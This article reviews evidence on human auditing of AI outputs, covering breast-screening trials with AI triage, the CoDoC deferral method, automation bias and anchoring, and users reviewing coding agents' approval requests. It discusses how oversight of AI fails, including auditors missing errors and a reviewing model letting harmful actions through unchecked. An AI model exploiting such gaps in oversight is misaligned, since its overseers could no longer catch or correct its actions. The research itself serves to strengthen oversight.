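In most European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether an AI system could choose the examinations that need a second reader. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports results for about 106,000 women, whom the trial randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard reading. The AI system gave each examination in the AI-supported group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read the 7% with a score of 10.

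| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that missed them and before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that this rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. That rules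 out an increase of 20%, the trial's preset limit, but doesn't show a reduction.

MASAI differs from a confidence threshold in two ways. Every examination still had a human reader, so the trial shows when a second check is unnecessary, not when a company can release an output unchecked. The system also selected examinations for a second reading by their predicted risk of cancer rather than by its uncertainty. A rule based on uncertainty would not select an almost certain cancer, whereas in MASAI two radiologists read it. At lower risks the two rules largely agree, because "no cancer" becomes less certain as the risk rises.

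Better allocation of readers can't by itself explain the extra cancers found, since the standard group had two readers for every examination. The most likely explanation is the information radiologists received. They saw the risk scores, and after reading an examination with a score of 8 or more, they could turn on marks that highlighted suspicious areas. They also often overruled the system. They were told to recall every woman in roughly the highest-risk 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them.

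Even specialists are imperfect auditors. In the standard group, two radiologists read every examination but did not detect about one in four of the cancers diagnosed by the end of the follow-up. Some of these cancers were probably not yet visible at screening, so the share of avoidable misses is lower.

### The German screening programme

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 463,094 women screened at 12 German sites. Two of the 119 participating radiologists read each examination, and each could choose whether to use software with AI support. The AI system gave an opinion only when its confidence was high. It tagged 57% of examinations as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious. If a radiologist judged a highly suspicious examination to be normal, the software showed an alert prompting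 the radiologist to look again.

Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and changed their minds after 1,077 of them. These changed decisions led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all the cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues did not yet know how many cancers the 1,156 rejected alerts had pointed to.

Radiologists found an estimated 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), with a similar recall rate. But the study was observational, and some radiologists used the AI software to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to other software for the rest, so the AI group contained fewer suspicious cases. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so more than half of the estimated benefit comes from the statistical correction for this habit. A check with a placebo in place of the AI support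 found little sign of remaining bias.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled five non-randomised studies, including the German one, and found a 22% higher detection rate with AI. The pooled increase was 13% in three trials with stronger designs, but the confidence interval ranged from a 17% decrease to a 55% increase. MASAI was the only randomised trial among them, so the case for higher detection depends heavily on it.

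The German figures also suggest that a "normal" tag may make people less careful. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with the tag and 30 seconds on those without a tag or alert. Among examinations that the system classified as normal, they found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 (20 in 154,891) when at least one of them used the AI software, and 0.23 per 1,000 (25 in 107,164) when neither did. With only 45 cancers and no random assignment, the difference could be due to chance or to the choice of cases. Still, showing auditors a high confidence score could make them less careful in the same way.

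### Deferral learned from clinicians' records

CoDoC, a system from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, is closer to the audits in the running example because it lets the AI system decide some cases alone. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, which appeared in the journal *Nature Medicine* in 2023. For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI system's confidence score, the clinician's verdict, and whether the patient turned out to have the disease. It uses these to estimate at which confidence scores the clinician does better than the AI system.

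Suppose the AI system's verdict at score *z* is "no disease". Passing the case to a clinician helps if the patient has the disease and the clinician notices it. It does harm if the patient is healthy and the clinician raises a false alarm. If the hospital gives weight $\lambda$ to sensitivity and $1-\lambda$ to specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared), the best rule is to defer when

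$$\lambda\,P(z,\ \text{clinician finds it} \mid \text{disease}) \;>\; (1-\lambda)\,P(z,\ \text{false alarm} \mid \text{no disease}).$$

A mirror-image rule applies when the AI system predicts disease. CoDoC smooths the estimated probabilities so that a few unusual records don't determine the cutoffs. Smoothing made little difference with large collections of past records, but it improved results on new cases when the collection was small.

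The researchers tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 British women. Compared with double reading, it produced 25% fewer false positives at the same sensitivity and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. In a second test, on chest X-rays from Bangladesh, CoDoC decided whether a commercial AI system or a radiologist should choose who needed a laboratory test for tuberculosis. It reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of the five commercial systems.

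For the other two systems, no deferral rule based on the confidence score could have helped much. The researchers showed this by letting CoDoC defer in up to ten separate ranges of the score and fitting those ranges directly to the test data. Fitting to the test data makes the results unrealistically good, yet they were barely better than those of either AI system alone, and both systems were already far more accurate than the radiologists. A company with past verdicts from its model and its auditors could run the same check before paying for audits.

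These results are based on verdicts that clinicians gave in ordinary practice before CoDoC existed. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) write in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that the research was purely theoretical and did not take place in real clinical settings. If CoDoC were deployed, clinicians would receive only the deferred cases and would know that the system had deferred them, which might change their accuracy.

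The German study tested a related method in practice between 2021 and 2023, but radiologists still read the cases on which the AI system was confident. Guidelines have also favoured the more cautious design. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Italian panel suggests using AI to decide whether one or two people read each mammogram, as in MASAI.

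### Anchoring on the model's answer

An auditor who sees the model's answer first may stick to it despite evidence against it, which psychologists call anchoring. Automation bias is a related tendency to trust a machine's output over conflicting information. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who notices a slightly irregular edge on a lump but dismisses it because the AI system rated the lump low risk.

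Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten experienced readers from the British screening service judge 60 mammograms without AI, then judge the same ones six weeks later with AI prompts. On the 14 cancers that the AI system had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. They also moved their eyes between points of the image less often.

On 14 healthy cases where the system had raised a false alarm, the readers correctly cleared 39%, up from 21%, so they didn't simply copy the AI system. The study was a small pilot, and no comparison group read the cases twice without AI, so some of the change may have other causes. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers urge caution in interpreting the results.

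The cancers that the system missed correspond to the errors an audit is supposed to catch. The next table applies the two sensitivities, and a still lower rate, to the running example. It assumes that auditors correct the same share of errors in every group and never make a correct output wrong.

| Share of errors corrected | Groups worth auditing | Total daily cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | C and D | $23,000 |
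| 71% | C and D | $29,380 |
| 39% | C and D | $36,420 |
| 20% | D | $39,000 |

At 39%, an audit in group C prevents $5.85 of losses and costs $5, so it is barely worthwhile. The difference between 39% and 71% is worth about $7,000 a day. A company could try to recover that money by hiding the model's answer until the auditor has reached one independently, but auditors will usually need more time to answer from scratch.

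Both screening studies used a simpler version of this idea, in which radiologists read the image before seeing the AI system's marks or alerts. Other remedies have only partly helped. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment with deliberately manipulated AI advice. Heat maps meant to explain the advice reduced biased decisions among junior readers from 41.7% to 20.0%, but the advice still misled senior readers in about one in six manipulated cases. José Daniel Sánchez's review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), cites a trial in which wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy.

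### Telling auditors that the model deferred

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested how people respond to a deferral. Participants judged whether there was an animal in each of 80 wildlife camera photographs that a model had deferred. Some photographs came with a note that the model had deferred, some with the model's prediction, some with both and some with neither.

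Participants were right 60.4% of the time when they knew about the deferral and 57.4% when they didn't. They were right 57.8% of the time when they saw the prediction and 60.2% when they didn't. The best message therefore mentioned the deferral but not the prediction, though each effect was only two or three percentage points.

The low accuracy in every condition matters more for audits. In the data that the researchers used to set the deferral rule, individual volunteers had been right about 96% of the time. A company that measured its auditors on ordinary outputs could badly overestimate their accuracy on the hardest ones. The gap is probably larger here than in most deployments, because the researchers chose the 80 photographs so that the model was wrong on half of them.

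In a medical study, the same kind of message had a harmful side effect. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute breathing failure, which can have several causes at once. On the study's difficult decisions, clinicians were right 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw wrong AI predictions. Replacing those predictions with the message "the model defers to you" recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then left out a necessary treatment significantly more often than they did without AI.

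This happened even though every clinician in that group had confirmed in advance that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. One possible reason is that the AI system still showed predictions for the patient's other possible conditions. A doctor who sees "likely" beside pneumonia and a deferral beside heart failure may take the deferral as a weak sign that the patient doesn't have heart failure. Bondi and colleagues' participants had only one question to answer for each photograph. The two studies also made different comparisons. Jabbour and colleagues measured the effect of a deferral relative to working without AI, while Bondi and colleagues compared different messages about deferred cases. The studies don't support a general rule about whether to announce a deferral.

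The mix of cases in the queue can also mislead people. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that common deferral rules can send people a disproportionate number of cases from rare classes. In an experiment with 226 participants, an unbalanced queue may have led to worse decisions. The paper tentatively suggests that people expect a certain mix of answers, like a student who doubts a fifth "true" in a row on a true-or-false test.

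Hard cases also take longer. In the German study, radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations with an alert, more than three times as long as on those without a tag or alert. Deferral rules often treat an auditor's accuracy as constant, but a full day of such cases could reduce it. Researchers have begun to study auditors whose performance changes, as in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026).

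### Vigilance when errors are rare

People are more likely to overlook something they seldom find. Hernström and colleagues cite a 2013 study of this effect in breast screening, and they designed MASAI partly around the effect. They showed radiologists the risk scores to create a "beneficial bias", in which radiologists look harder for cancer in high-risk examinations and raise fewer false alarms in low-risk ones.

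Auditing the least confident outputs gives auditors more reason to stay alert. They find an error in half of the outputs from group D, compared with one in a hundred random outputs from group A.

Low vigilance would also undermine the third view, because random audits measure the error rate correctly only if auditors notice the errors. Suppose the error probability in group B doubled from 4% to 8%, but auditors noticed only half of the errors there. Ten days of random audits would find about 20 errors in 500 outputs, which is what the company would expect from perfect auditors at the old rate. The company would therefore leave B unaudited and keep losing money.

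The company could reduce this problem by mixing random and targeted audits in the same queue and hiding the confidence scores. In the mixed design with 500 audits described earlier, about a quarter of the outputs in the queue would be wrong, and auditors couldn't tell which outputs had high scores. Hiding the scores would remove the beneficial bias that MASAI's readers had. But random audits are meant to catch errors with high confidence scores, and seeing a score of 99% would discourage auditors from looking for them.

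Most laboratory studies can't show how strong these effects are in practice, because they use a far higher proportion of positive cases than people would normally see. Two thirds of the mammograms in Taib and colleagues' test showed cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in MASAI. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports that Jeremy Wolfe, who co-wrote the 2013 study, made a similar point about another experiment and called for tests at realistic rates of disease.

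### Approving the actions of agents

AI agents send users many requests to review, and few contain errors. Users accept 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts, but that rate doesn't show how well they check them. If 7% of the requests were harmful, users who accepted 93% could be making no mistakes. If one request in a hundred were harmful, a user who approved everything would be right 99% of the time and might not learn of the harmful one until much later.

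A second model can screen requests so that bad ones make up a larger share of those the user sees. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewing agent denied 7 of 720 requests, and only three led to a question for the user. A person who checked all 720 would have found about one bad request in a hundred, assuming that the reviewing agent was right. Someone who receives three questions has more time for each and more reason to take it seriously. But no person checks any harmful actions that the reviewing agent approves.

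A company could measure how often users catch harmful actions by inserting test requests that ought to be refused, in a setting where approving them does no damage. Acceptance rates and interruption counts don't measure this. If users refused 20 of 50 test requests, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would be roughly 28% to 54%. The tests would have to resemble real mistakes, because users who spot an absurd request may still miss a plausible one.

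### From images to text and code

The medical percentages should not be applied to text or code. A screening radiologist answers one question about each examination, often in under a minute, and most of the MASAI readers read more than 5,000 examinations a year. An auditor of a long report must check many claims against their sources and may have seen few reports of the same kind. Auditors of code, unlike radiologists, can run the program and test it, though tests reveal only the faults they were written to detect.

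Anchoring may be harder to avoid with text. A radiologist can study an image before seeing the AI system's opinion, but the text an auditor reviews is the model's answer. To judge it independently, the auditor would have to research the question from scratch, which could take as much work as doing the task without AI. For a report, a company could instead start by giving auditors only a list of the claims and sources, so that they check each claim before reading the model's reasoning.

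The closest evidence on text comes from a trial, described by José Daniel Sánchez, in which physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a 2023 language model. Physicians with access to the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92%. The physicians were using the model as an aid, not auditing its finished answers, so the trial doesn't provide a correction rate. It does show that people can have access to a better answer and fail to benefit from it. The risk that auditors will change correct answers to wrong ones also grows as models improve.

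Auditors may also lose skill if they rely on AI for the rest of their work. The same review cites a study of doctors performing colonoscopies (bowel examinations). When they worked without AI, their detection rate for a common type of growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI became routine. The study only compared the periods before and after, so something else may have caused the decline. If a company measures its auditors' correction rate only when it introduces the system, that figure could be too high a year later.
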